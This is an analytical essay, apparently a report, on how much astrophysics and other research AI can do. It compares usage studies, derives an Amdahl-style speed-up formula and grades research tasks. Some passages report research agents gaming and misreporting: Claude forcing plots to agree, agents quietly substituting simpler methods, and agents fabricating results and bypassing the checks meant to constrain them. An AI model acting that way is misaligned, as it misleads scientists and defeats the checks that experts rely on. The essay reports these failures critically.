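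By contrast, in OpenAI's study of 1,819 academics, Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages.

The two companies' figures differ partly because they counted different things. Anthropic counted sessions, so someone who opens Claude Code thirty times a week counts thirty times as much as someone who opens it once, while OpenAI's figure is for the average scientist. The amount of work in a session or message also varies. A single agent session can contain hours of analysis, while someone polishing an abstract may send a dozen short messages.

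The products attract different people too. According to 新智元, computer scientists are 4.3 per cent of researchers but account for 32.7 per cent of the Claude Code research sessions. Anthropic's data cover only personal subscriptions, and OpenAI's come from academics on a special research plan, so neither set of logs is a representative sample of scientists. If a scientist uses Claude for code and ChatGPT for reading, each set of logs would show only one of those uses.

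The two studies disagree less than they seem to about how much scientists use AI for ideas. Liao and colleagues report the share of scientists who used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, 68 per cent, while Anthropic counted sessions and found few of that kind. A physicist who asks about a new idea once a month counts towards the 68 per cent, though her question may be one message in several hundred. Having ideas also takes up only about 7 per cent of research time, so it would be a small part of the logs even if AI helped with every idea.

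In OpenAI's study, scientists who were still looking for a direction often asked the AI to propose one, but you can't tell from a log what they did with the proposal. A scientist may have based her next grant application on it or never used it.

Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, a check or a revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. This is some of the best evidence of how much supervision AI gets in ordinary research, but the other two thirds did not necessarily succeed unaided. A scientist may check a formula on paper, run the code herself or give up on a useless answer without sending another message. Some follow-ups also come from scientists who liked the answer and wanted more detail.

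### Why low use isn't proof of low ability

Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) sums up Anthropic's study by saying that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they call hardest. But if the logs show that scientists seldom use AI for a task, that doesn't necessarily mean AI is bad at it.

People leave capable tools unused for many reasons. A scientist may not know that an agent can do the task, or her data may include patient records that she isn't allowed to upload. Checking the agent's answer may take longer than doing the work herself, or she may enjoy the work and want to keep doing it. Low use can also mean that AI is bad at the task, but usage logs don't show which of these reasons applies.

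The social science trial shows how much the use of AI depends on access and habit. After the free months ended, 31 per cent of the Claude group were paying for Claude Max themselves, compared with 14 per cent of the control group. Claude had the same abilities for both groups, so they can't explain the difference. Among respondents not influenced by the free offer, regular use of coding agents rose from 20 per cent in March to 40 per cent in early October. Better models may account for part of that rise, but people were also still finding out what the existing ones could do.

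Experience matters even among people with the same tools. OpenAI compared the heaviest fifth of users in each field with their peers in June and July 2026. Nearly 7 per cent of the heavy users' requests were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, against 3.5 per cent of everyone else's. This could mean that the others are underusing the AI or that the heavy users are just more optimistic about it, and somebody would have to grade the results to find out which.

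Heavy use doesn't prove high ability either. The programmers in METR's first trial usually chose to use AI when they were allowed to, and it slowed them down. Usage logs are most useful for choosing what to test. If scientists almost never ask AI to plan an experiment, a research group can give AI twenty past planning decisions and have experts grade its answers.

### Forty-five years of papers

Published papers take longer to appear than logs, but they cover far more people and don't depend on anyone's memory. They can also show what happens to a whole field. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study accepted by Nature, analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained for the study used titles and abstracts to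 identify 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Human experts confirmed that the model was usually right.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after 7.3 years on average, 1.4 years sooner than the others.

Hao and colleagues found that the advantage in papers and citations remained when they compared people with similar early careers. This comparison removes some of the selection problem, but a publication record doesn't include ambition, money or a helpful supervisor. In the social science trial, the early adopters' lead in papers was nearly eight times the effect estimated from the lottery. A threefold advantage among people who chose to use AI is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if everyone had it.

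Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with software that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less of this space than batches of other papers did, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of their subfields. Follow-on engagement between scientists was also 22 per cent lower for AI research.

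The best explanation they found was that AI methods need a lot of data, so people who use them concentrate on topics where data is plentiful. A topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference. Fujimura's agents similarly kept choosing the same satellite data, and the scientists in the Google survey reported a tilt towards safer questions.

The finding still doesn't establish that AI has narrowed science as a whole. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so these papers could have clustered while the rest spread out. Papers that share any one method, such as electron microscopy, may also cover a smaller range than papers in general. Comparing AI with other popular methods would show whether it narrows research more than they do.

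The study is even weaker evidence about the 90 per cent claim, because most of the AI it covers is older tools. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which recognise patterns in images. A biologist who trains such a network to count cells still chooses the question, writes most of the code and drafts the paper. The study also analyses LLMs, but Hao and colleagues call that analysis preliminary.

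Their method would also miss much of what LLMs now do. An astrophysicist whose agent wrote all her analysis code may not mention the agent in her title or abstract, so the method would count her paper as not using AI. A project begun with Claude Code in March 2026 may not appear in a journal until 2027 or later.

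## Work out what a share of tasks means for research output

A scientist who hands 90 per cent of her work to AI won't necessarily produce ten times as much. Her output also depends on how long the AI takes, how long she spends checking its work, and how long she takes to do the other 10 per cent.

### The speed-up formula

Call the share of the work that AI does s, measured in the hours it took before AI. After the change, a project has three parts:

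1. The work AI can't do takes as long as ever, which is 1 − s of the old time.
2. AI does its share k times as fast, so that takes s ÷ k.
3. Checking takes a fraction v of the time the AI's share used to take, which is s × v.

Adding these gives the new time as a fraction of the old, and the speed-up is 1 divided by that fraction:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s × (1/k + v))

Without the checking term, this is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

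Suppose a project used to take a scientist 100 hours, and AI now does 90 hours of that work 20 times as fast, in 4.5 hours. If checking the AI's work takes a quarter of the original 90 hours, that adds 22.5 hours. The scientist's own part still takes 10 hours, so the total is 37 hours and she works 2.7 times as fast. The table shows the same calculation for 60 and 99 per cent, the ends of the Princeton professor's range.

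| Share AI does | Instant, no checking | 20 times as fast, no checking | 20 times as fast, checking takes a quarter of the old time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 |

Whether the professor's true figure is 60% or 99% matters a great deal if the AI's work needs no checking, but much less if she has to check it. If checking takes a quarter of the time the work used to take her, even an instant AI that did everything could make her only four times as fast. A quarter is realistic, judging by what scientists in the Google survey said about checking.

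Faster models would therefore help her less than more reliable ones. If the AI in the 90 per cent case worked instantly, the speed-up would rise from 2.7 to 3.1. If she could halve the checking instead, it would rise to 3.9.

### Ninety per cent of what?

SciNet estimates that research fills only 14.6 hours of a scientist's 40-hour week. An AI that does 90 per cent of that research would therefore do about a third of the whole job. Even if the AI were instant and needed no checking, the scientist would do her whole job only 1.5 times as fast. With the more realistic assumptions, the figure is 1.3.

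Her research output could still rise 2.7 times if she keeps spending 14.6 hours a week on research. So the smaller base doesn't refute a claim about research output.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that tasks happen one after another. If an agent runs overnight, its 4.5 hours take up none of the scientist's working time. Waiting for data, however, limits the gain. A project with three months of work and nine months of waiting for a telescope takes about ten months instead of twelve if the work goes 2.7 times as fast. If the scientist works on other projects while she waits, her output may rise much more than the speed of any one project, but only if there is enough telescope time for all of them.

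It also assumes that every paper needs the same mix of tasks. Suppose an astrophysicist spends half her time on simulations and half on comparing them with observations, and AI makes the simulations 20 times as fast, with no time spent checking them. If each paper needs one simulation and one comparison, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.9, and she now spends 95 per cent of her time on comparisons.

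But she might use cheap simulations to make up for scarce observations, for example by exploring hundreds of possible galaxies before deciding which real ones to study. Economists often model this kind of substitution by assuming that people keep dividing their time as before. If AI multiplies her productivity by g on a share s of the work, then

output rises by a factor of g^s

which here is √20, or 4.5. If simulations could replace comparisons completely, she would do nothing else and the factor would be 20. The same AI thus produces a gain of anywhere from 1.9 to 20, depending on how far one task can stand in for another.

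In the 90 per cent case with checking, substitution matters much less. AI makes its share of the work 3.3 times as productive, so the gain can only be between 2.7 and 3.3.

A scientist can also change what she studies. If she switches from a project where AI can do 60 per cent of the work to one where it can do 90 per cent, her speed-up rises from 1.7 to 2.7. She will publish more papers, but on different questions.

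### When one wrong step spoils the paper

So far, the formula counts a wrong paper as output. In the earlier example, the AI gets 95 per cent of its steps right, and the scientist fixes four in five of its errors when she checks. She makes no mistakes of her own. The table shows what she finishes in the time one project used to take, if the AI does 90 per cent of the work 20 times as fast.

| AI steps in the project | Checking | Projects finished | Right | Wrong |
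|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 6.9 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 20 | A quarter of the old time | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 102 | None | 6.9 | 0.04 | 6.9 |
| 102 | A quarter of the old time | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

For the short project, skipping the checks produces slightly more correct papers, but they are mixed in with nearly twice as many wrong ones, and nobody knows which are which. For a project as long as Schwartz's, skipping the checks produces almost nothing of value. Even with the checks, the scientist finishes about as many correct papers as she did without AI. She would need a more reliable AI or better checks to gain anything.

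### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's November 2026 study put estimates for real fields into an economic model. It asked how much more research the same budget would buy under three assumptions about AI. In the first, everyone uses AI with its current abilities. In the second, AI does 75 per cent of the work that doesn't need hands, and in the third it does all of that work. 新智元 and Radar Digital report these increases in output:

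| Field | Current AI, used by everyone | 75% of non-physical work | All non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | about 7 times | 15–16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | about 8 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2–3 times | 3–4 times |

The arts start even lower than chemistry, at 1.35, because much of the work is interpretation, which is hard to turn into exercises for training a model. But little of the work is physical, so if AI learned to interpret anyway, the arts would also reach 15 or 16, while chemists would still have to wait for their experiments.

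The model works in money instead of hours. It prices a researcher at $95 an hour and an agent at $30, and assumes that the agent needs 0.2 hours to do what takes a person one. Replacing an hour of human work therefore costs $6, and

95 ÷ 6 = 15.8

which is where the ceiling of 16 comes from. An agent that takes a fifth of the time is only five times as fast. The rest of the gain comes from spending the salary budget on many agents at once. The sixteenfold figure is thus a poor guide to what would happen if a university kept its scientists and gave each of them an AI.

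The maximum gain also assumes that nobody is paid to check the results. If a researcher spent 15 minutes checking the agent's work for each hour it replaced, that hour would cost $6 for the agent and $23.75 for her time, and output would rise to only 3.2 times its old level. 新智元 notes that halving the price of AI would double the maximum gain. With that much checking, it would raise the gain only from 3.2 to 3.6 times.

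If we replace 1/k with the AI's cost as a fraction of a person's (6/95) and set v to zero, the speed-up formula gives results close to those in the first column. Anthropic thinks current AI could take over 27 to 52 per cent of research hours. For those two shares, the formula gives gains of 1.34 and 1.95, close to the results for the arts and computer science.

The other columns are higher than the formula allows. The formula gives 3.4 for a field where AI does 75 per cent of the work and 2.3 for a laboratory field where it does 60 per cent, while the version with substitution gives 7.9 and 5.2. So the larger gains probably depend on scientists moving effort to tasks that AI has sped up, or on the automated work being a bigger share of some fields than of others. We can't tell from records of how people use Claude today how far scientists could reorganise their research around a much better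 system.

PyTorchKR stresses that the study presents these as scenarios, not forecasts. Radar Digital adds that the model doesn't fully account for equipment and materials, or for the quality of the hypotheses. Both omissions probably inflate the estimated gains. A chemist who runs three times as many experiments needs more chemicals, and won't make three times as many discoveries if the extra hypotheses are worse than the old ones.

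Even the first scenario assumes that everyone has adopted AI and uses it well, and in Anthropic's trial a free subscription alone didn't clearly increase the number of papers. Radar Digital reports that about 40 per cent of the 528 scientists in the November study expect AI to carry out whole research projects independently by 2030, and 64 per cent by 2035. Another 16 per cent think it never will. A broader sample, with fewer people who already use AI, might be less optimistic.

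### Computer science has experiments too

The figures for computer science look most doubtful for research on AI itself, where an experiment may need thousands of chips for weeks. Such experiments are expensive even though they involve no physical work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that computing power for experiments limits the output of AI research. Its very rough guess is that a leading company uses 60 per cent of its computing power to serve customers, 30 per cent to train the next model and 10 per cent for experiments. Automated researchers would run on the same chips. If their ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers, the company would do best to use the chips for experiments instead.

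This argument is too strong if people can't design and code experiments fast enough to keep the chips busy. How well the AI chooses experiments also matters. On the tasks in TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the chip time, which is as good as having twice as many chips. But the main point holds. An unnamed Anthropic researcher quoted by 新智元 agrees that the bottlenecks are now ideas and computing power, and no longer code.

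### AI as a method of invention

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of a method of inventing, because it was a way to breed new varieties for many different places. Codreanu and colleagues write that if AI is also a method of inventing, it would speed up productivity growth for a long time.

Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl set out the reasoning in a March 2026 chapter that is also called *AI in Science*. In their model,

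new knowledge per year = research productivity × existing knowledge × number of scientists

Dividing both sides by existing knowledge gives the growth rate of knowledge, which equals productivity times the number of scientists. Doubling productivity once would therefore double the growth rate permanently. Knowledge that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years, while at 4 per cent it almost quadruples in that time.

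That result holds only if existing knowledge makes new discoveries proportionally easier. Many economists suspect that ideas are getting harder to find. If so, a single doubling of research productivity would produce a burst of discoveries, but growth would then slow again unless AI kept improving.

Agrawal and his co-authors divide research productivity into four stages that multiply together: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. If AI made the design stage ten times as productive but led scientists to questions a fifth as good, overall productivity would only double. Counting hours also misses that a chemist with a better way of choosing molecules can get more discoveries from the same number of experiments, so AI can ease the laboratory bottleneck without doing any lab work. But if one experiment in five already succeeds, better choices can multiply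 the successes by at most five.

The chapter assumes that human judgement will remain essential for perhaps ten years, but offers no way to test this. It also describes economists' wide disagreement about growth. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add at most 0.9 per cent to GDP over ten years, but he left out any revolution in science because he thought one unlikely in that time. So his estimate isn't evidence that AI can't speed up research, and the mathematics of autumn 2026 is a reason to doubt his assumption.

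Chad Jones is more open to very fast growth, but his recent work also emphasises bottlenecks. According to the chapter, Jones calculated in 2026 that even infinite automation of all cognitive labour, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50 per cent. The speed-up formula gives the same answer: 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5. In a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, automation raises output just 4 per cent above its usual path after 20 years and 19 per cent after 40, because the tasks that improve most slowly hold back the rest. These figures are for the whole economy, where much more of the work is physical than in mathematics or theoretical physics.

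Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in 2024 that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up. Anthropic's own study now estimates a three- or fourfold gain in biology, even if AI does everything that doesn't need hands. Under the speed-up formula, a tenfold gain would also require laboratory work to become about six times as productive, assuming that 40 per cent of the work is physical and using Anthropic's price for AI. Robots might achieve that, or AI might choose experiments so well that biologists need far fewer of them.

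## A worked example: the 90 per cent claim in astrophysics

Astrophysics is a good test case for the whole procedure. The professor who made the 90 per cent claim works in the field, as does David Kipping, who reported the claim, and little of the work is manual. In *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe most astrophysicists' daily work as entirely computational.

The claim tested here is that AI can do tasks that fill 90 per cent of an astrophysicist's research hours, based on how those hours were spent before AI. Each task gets one grade for early 2026, when the professor spoke, and another for December. A task is graded "unaided" only if AI succeeds at least four times in five. It doesn't count as "supervised" if the expert has to supply the answer herself. Tasks on which nobody has good evidence are graded "not yet".

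### The tasks and their hours

SciNet, the database by Althoff and his colleagues, is the best source of weights, but its published averages cover all fields and probably include student supervision under teaching. The table therefore uses an assumed 15 hours in every 100 for supervision and splits the other 85 according to SciNet's shares where they apply. Modelling and coding have two rows each because AI does some parts of them much better than others.

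| Task | Hours in 100 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the literature | 9 | Assumption |
| Choosing a question | 6 | SciNet (ideas and hypotheses) |
| Winning telescope time | 4 | SciNet's total for writing, assumed split |
| Writing papers | 10 | SciNet's total for writing, assumed split |
| Reducing data (turning raw observations into measurements) | 11 | SciNet's total for data analysis, assumed split |
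| Interpreting results | 12 | SciNet's total for data analysis, assumed split |
| Setting up a physical model | 8 | Assumption |
| Calculating its consequences | 7 | Assumption |
| Short scripts (up to half an hour each) | 10 | Assumption |
| Large or specialised codes | 8 | Assumption |
| Supervising students | 15 | Assumption |

The biggest assumption concerns data gathering, which takes 28.6 per cent of research time in SciNet. Observatories and public archives supply much of astronomers' data, so the table reassigns those hours to reading, modelling and coding.

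Such choices can matter a lot. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), a study of ordinary occupations, finds that AI could help with only about 4 per cent of a forest and conservation worker's time. The tasks it could help with, such as tallying trees, take up little of the day.

### Reading and writing

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' literature searches for eight real projects with those of three AI tools from mid-2025. The experts chose 194 references, and the tools produced 701. For each tool, less than 6 per cent of the combined references appeared in both the expert's list and the AI's. Of the references that only the AI listed, 3 per cent didn't exist and 64 per cent had at least one wrong detail, most often the first author.

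The low overlap is weaker evidence against the AI than it seems. Each project had only one expert, and a second might have chosen quite different papers. In addition, a paper counted as a match only if the expert and the AI had put it in the same category, such as "recent" or "highly cited".

The wrong details were a real fault, but newer models may have fixed it. In July 2026 ChatGPT Pro 5.5 listed 44 papers for one of the projects and gave correct details for all 40 that the expert hadn't chosen. But it found only four of the expert's 14. It stayed close to the project's keywords, while the expert had also gone back to the underlying field theory.

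Reading is therefore "supervised" at both dates, because someone who knows the field still has to find the papers that the AI misses.

*Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graduate class in autumn 2025 whose students used LLMs to work in a research area new to them, on an unsolved problem about galaxies. Every student had a draft paper by the end of term, but only about half thought the models had saved them time.

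Sokol reports one possible example of AI writing a paper unaided. A 20-year-old in Chennai claimed to have built a system that conceived, carried out and wrote a study of a distant radio source. By his account, a journal of the American Astronomical Society accepted the paper in March, then rejected it because he hadn't disclosed how he had used AI. One acceptance can't show how often such a system succeeds. In *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026), Rao adopts "AI can write papers but cannot do astrophysics" as a deliberately extreme assumption, so the paper isn't evidence for either half of that statement.

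### Telescope time and the choice of question

Astronomers compete for telescope time by writing proposals. According to *How to access astronomical observation facilities ?* (2026), requests for most large ground-based telescopes reach five to seven times the available hours in some rounds. AI can help one applicant win time, but if it improves every proposal equally, just as many will be rejected.

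Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, tested the planning that goes into a proposal. For each of eight projects, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and so did three AI models from mid-2025. Four senior researchers scored the plans without knowing who had written them. The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51.

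Two newer AI models also reviewed the plans and scored the AI ones about a point higher than the human ones. An observatory that let AI rank proposals might therefore reward applicants for using it. STScI, which manages science operations for the Hubble and Webb telescopes, allows applicants to use generative AI if they acknowledge it, but restricts reviewers separately. When Nazari, Jerabkova and Patat surveyed users of the European Southern Observatory's telescopes, 20 to 30 per cent said they used LLMs to prepare proposals and about 3 per cent to review them.

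Winning telescope time is rated "supervised" at both dates, though a full proposal is much longer than a one-page plan. The same test is no evidence that AI can choose a research question, because experts supplied the title, background and goal of every project.

There is little evidence on how well AI chooses research questions, and it is weak. In September 2025 a visiting speaker at New York University ran Denario, a system of research agents, during his talk. As papers appeared on the screen, he told an audience of mostly graduate students that nobody needed graduate students any more. Matthew Daunt, one of those students, told Sokol that even the most impressive papers didn't look very useful. That is one person's opinion of an old system, but more recent tests of research judgement don't show that AI chooses questions well either. The grade for choosing questions is "not yet" at both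 dates.

### Data, code and calculations

ReplicationBench tests whether agents can reproduce 20 published astrophysics papers. Ye and colleagues divided the papers into 111 tasks, most written by one of the original paper's authors. The agent receives the data and a copy of the paper with the key numbers removed, and has up to six hours. One easy task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). One of the hardest is to rebuild a simulation code's method for calculating gravity, which might take an expert weeks.

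The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22 per cent, or 39 per cent when only its best attempts counted. Agents often gave up early or replaced the paper's method with a simpler one. A supervisor can tell an agent to keep going but would need to know the field to notice some of the other mistakes. Grading data reduction as "supervised" in early 2026 is therefore generous.

By the autumn, agents could operate astronomers' software much better. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 each passed three out of three astronomy tasks in *OSWorld-Science* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra passed two. But each model had only one try per task, so a model that passed all three could have a true success rate as low as 29 per cent (0.29³ ≈ 0.025). The rating for data reduction therefore stays at "supervised".

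Agents have also begun to collect data. *AI“仰望星空” 从算数据走向参与观测* (Lu, 2026) describes StarWhisper, a Chinese system that plans observations around the weather and the state of the telescope. People still decide what to look for. The system has flagged eight candidates for very young supernovae, and two of those alerts led to further observations.

For short scripts, the best evidence comes from outside astrophysics. In January 2026 the longest time horizon of any model was about five hours. If that model's success rate fell with task length as GPT-6 Astra's does, it could complete half-hour tasks about four times in five, which is just enough to rate short scripts "unaided". Larger programs are harder, and Zabludoff's students had trouble getting complex ones to work and fetching data from archives.

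Digital Watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing* describes a more ambitious project, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program like those cosmologists use to model the afterglow of the Big Bang. An agent can check such a program's results against those of existing, trusted programs. A program for a new problem has no such reference, so an expert has to find other ways to check it. Large codes are "supervised" at both dates.

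Calculation improved the most. In early 2026 Schwartz had to find the error in Claude's central formula himself, but by October GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 specialist calculations from single prompts. The grade for calculation therefore rises from "supervised" to "unaided".

This covers only calculations with a known kind of answer. In spring 2026 Cecilia Garraffo gave Claude and ChatGPT a much harder test, a problem whose answer nobody knew. She asked them for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative to Einstein's theory of gravity. She told Sokol that they failed "miserably", and that Claude wrote an impressive-looking paper that only restated existing ideas. Setting up a model, which includes choosing the assumptions, is "supervised" at both dates. The reviewers in Liu's study found the AI's choice of methods acceptable, but only after an expert had set the goal.

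### Interpreting the result

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, asked agents to reproduce a 2022 study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The study found that these stars spread out over about 2.7 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is 3,260 light years). The agents confirmed that the stars cluster near the centre, but couldn't reproduce that distance.

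The paper left three choices open: which stars to include, whether to leave out part of the sky, and whether to correct the parallaxes. A parallax is the tiny shift in a star's position as the Earth goes round the Sun, and

distance in kiloparsecs = 1 ÷ parallax in milliarcseconds

A star with a parallax of 0.125 therefore seems to be 8 kiloparsecs away. Adding the correction of 0.02 mentioned in the paper would reduce the distance to 1 ÷ 0.145, or 6.9 kiloparsecs.

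Wang and colleagues had the agents run all 12 combinations of the choices (3 × 2 × 2). The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one combination, which included the correction, gave about 2.70. The agents had read the correction in the paper at the start, but didn't identify it as important until they could compare the 12 results. An experienced astronomer might have seen at once that it mattered.

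The match is weak evidence that the agents understood the method, because 12 results spread over that range could easily include one near 2.7. The agents did make the connection once the experiment was set up to reveal it, and GPT-6 Astra has found errors in experts' own calculations. Interpretation is therefore "supervised" for December. It is "not yet" for early 2026, because Claude forced its plots to agree in Schwartz's project.

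An expert also has to watch for dishonest shortcuts. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) lists three recurring failures of research agents: they fabricate results, bypass the checks meant to constrain them, and don't act on their own reviews.

### Supervising students

In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), the cosmologist Minas Karamanis imagines two doctoral students, Alice and Bob, with similar projects. Alice does the work herself and often gets stuck. Bob has an AI agent read, code and write for him. After a year, each publishes one sound paper, but only Alice can tell when something is wrong with a plot by looking at it.

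It is a thought experiment, not a measurement, but it shows what supervision is meant to produce. Rafael Martínez-Galarza of the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told Sokol that he could turn many of his discussions with students into prompts and get results much faster. That would finish the students' projects without training the students. AI can explain a method, but there is no good evidence that it can train a student to be an independent scientist, so the grade is "not yet" at both dates.

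### The completed table

| Task | Hours | Early 2026 | December 2026 | Main reason for the grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 9 | Supervised | Supervised | Citations have improved, but searches miss papers an expert wants |
| Choosing a question | 6 | Not yet | Not yet | Experts set the question in the best test |
| Winning telescope time | 4 | Supervised | Supervised | AI plans matched human ones once an expert had set the goal |
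| Writing papers | 10 | Supervised | Supervised | Drafts come easily, but someone must check them |
| Reducing data | 11 | Supervised | Supervised | Agents can run the steps but miss corrections |
| Interpreting | 12 | Not yet | Supervised | Agents saw what mattered only after a planned comparison |
| Setting up a model | 8 | Supervised | Supervised | An expert has to set the goal and check the assumptions |
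| Calculating | 7 | Supervised | Unaided | GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 problems |
| Short scripts | 10 | Unaided | Unaided | Success about four times in five, even in January |
| Large codes | 8 | Supervised | Supervised | New codes have no trusted program to match |
| Supervising students | 15 | Not yet | Not yet | No evidence that AI can train a scientist |
| **Total, at least supervised** | **100** | **67** | **79** | |
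| **Total, unaided** | **100** | **10** | **17** | |

The next table shows the effect of changing one doubtful weight or grade at a time. All figures are percentages of hours, and "supervised" includes the tasks that AI can do unaided.

| Change | Supervised, early 2026 | Supervised, December | Unaided, early 2026 | Unaided, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 79 | 10 | 17 |
| Leave out supervising students | 79 | 93 | 12 | 20 |
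| A group leader supervises for 30 hours in 100 | 55 | 65 | 8 | 14 |
| A theorist spends the hours for telescope proposals and data reduction on calculation | 67 | 79 | 10 | 32 |
| Interpreting is "supervised" at both dates | 79 | 79 | 10 | 17 |
| Interpreting is "not yet" at both dates | 67 | 67 | 10 | 17 |
| Reducing data is "not yet" in early 2026 | 56 | 79 | 10 | 17 |
| Choosing a question is "supervised" at both dates | 73 | 85 | 10 | 17 |
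| Short scripts are only "supervised" | 67 | 79 | 0 | 7 |
| Reading, reducing data and large codes are "unaided" in December | 67 | 79 | 10 | 45 |

The rise in the supervised total during 2026 depends entirely on the grade for interpreting, which is based on little evidence. The gap between supervised and unaided work is much more certain. Even for a theorist with no students, and with the generous grades in the last row, the unaided share in December is only 58 per cent.

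### Which wording holds

The table suggests that in early 2026, with an expert in charge, AI can do tasks that fill about two thirds of an astrophysicist's research hours. That is within the professor's range of 60 to 99 per cent, but well below his central figure of 90. To reach 90, we would have to leave out supervising students and accept that AI could already interpret results under an expert's supervision. He may well have meant to leave students out, since he spoke of reasoning, mathematics, problem-solving and code.

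A version of his figure holds for December 2026. With an expert in charge, AI can do about 90 per cent of the work on an astrophysicist's own research, but it can't choose the question. If the work includes training students, the figure is nearer 80 per cent. The claim that AI can do 90 per cent of an astrophysicist's work by itself is unsupported at either date. These percentages don't measure time saved, because they leave out the hours the expert spends checking.

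### "The tests are out of date"

Someone who thinks these grades are too low can point out that many of the failures come from models that scientists have since replaced. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, makes the same point about the published evidence in general. Scores on the same test can rise quickly with later models. On one set of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 17 per cent in October 2024 to 64 per cent in February 2026. So ReplicationBench's 22 per cent should not be taken as a measure of GPT-6 Astra.

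This is a good reason to expect the totals to rise, but newer models still struggle to finish whole studies. *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) set 93 tasks based on papers in fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics, and reran every submission from scratch. It tested ten systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The best system fully reproduced 13 papers, or 14 per cent, and the highest average score for partial progress was 59 per cent.

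Some of those failures may be due to omissions in the papers. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 13 astronomy papers in Nature left open at least one choice that an agent would need to make. But a new project leaves more choices open than a published paper does, so an agent that needs complete instructions would still need an expert.

### "The supervision is the physics"

Karamanis, by contrast, argues that counting everything AI does under supervision credits it with the expert's work. Schwartz caught Claude's errors because he had spent decades doing such calculations by hand. If Bob had supervised the same project, the paper would have been wrong and nobody would have known. Karamanis expects stronger models to let supervised agents tackle a wider range of problems, but not to remove the need for someone who understands the physics.

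Calculation is a counterexample to part of Karamanis's argument, because GPT-6 Astra needed no steering on TheoPhysEval. Schwartz's expertise was also not the whole job, since with AI he finished in two weeks what he thought would take him months alone. But Karamanis is right about most of the work in the table, where 62 of the 100 hours in December are for tasks that AI can do only with an expert in charge.

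This is the more serious worry behind the warnings of June 2026. Sokol wrote that many scientists fear AI could bring about "the death of astrophysics as a human endeavor" if people let it into every part of research. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *'AI tools could lead to nothing less than the death of astrophysics'*, dropped both the condition and the words "as a human endeavor". According to the article's summary, AI had also "solved years of astrophysics work within minutes". This seems to refer to an account by Alyssa Goodman of the Center for Astrophysics, who told Sokol that ChatGPT had taken a few minutes to solve a data-fitting problem that her group had failed to solve for years. The result was impressive, but a problem that goes unsolved for years doesn't represent years of full-time work.

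In *Agentic research is oxymoronic* (2026), Natalie Hogg argues that agents remove human interpretation from science and will make people distrust the literature. Neither has to happen as long as experts interpret the results themselves, but someone has to train those experts. If students learn to spot errors by writing scripts and doing calculations, they most need to practise the tasks that AI now does best.

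A department could test this by randomly assigning students to use agents from the start or only after a year of working by hand. Both groups would then look for planted errors in an AI-written paper. If the first group found as many as the second, Karamanis's fear would look exaggerated. If it found far fewer, the department would have a reason to limit students' use of AI, no matter how much of the work AI was doing.
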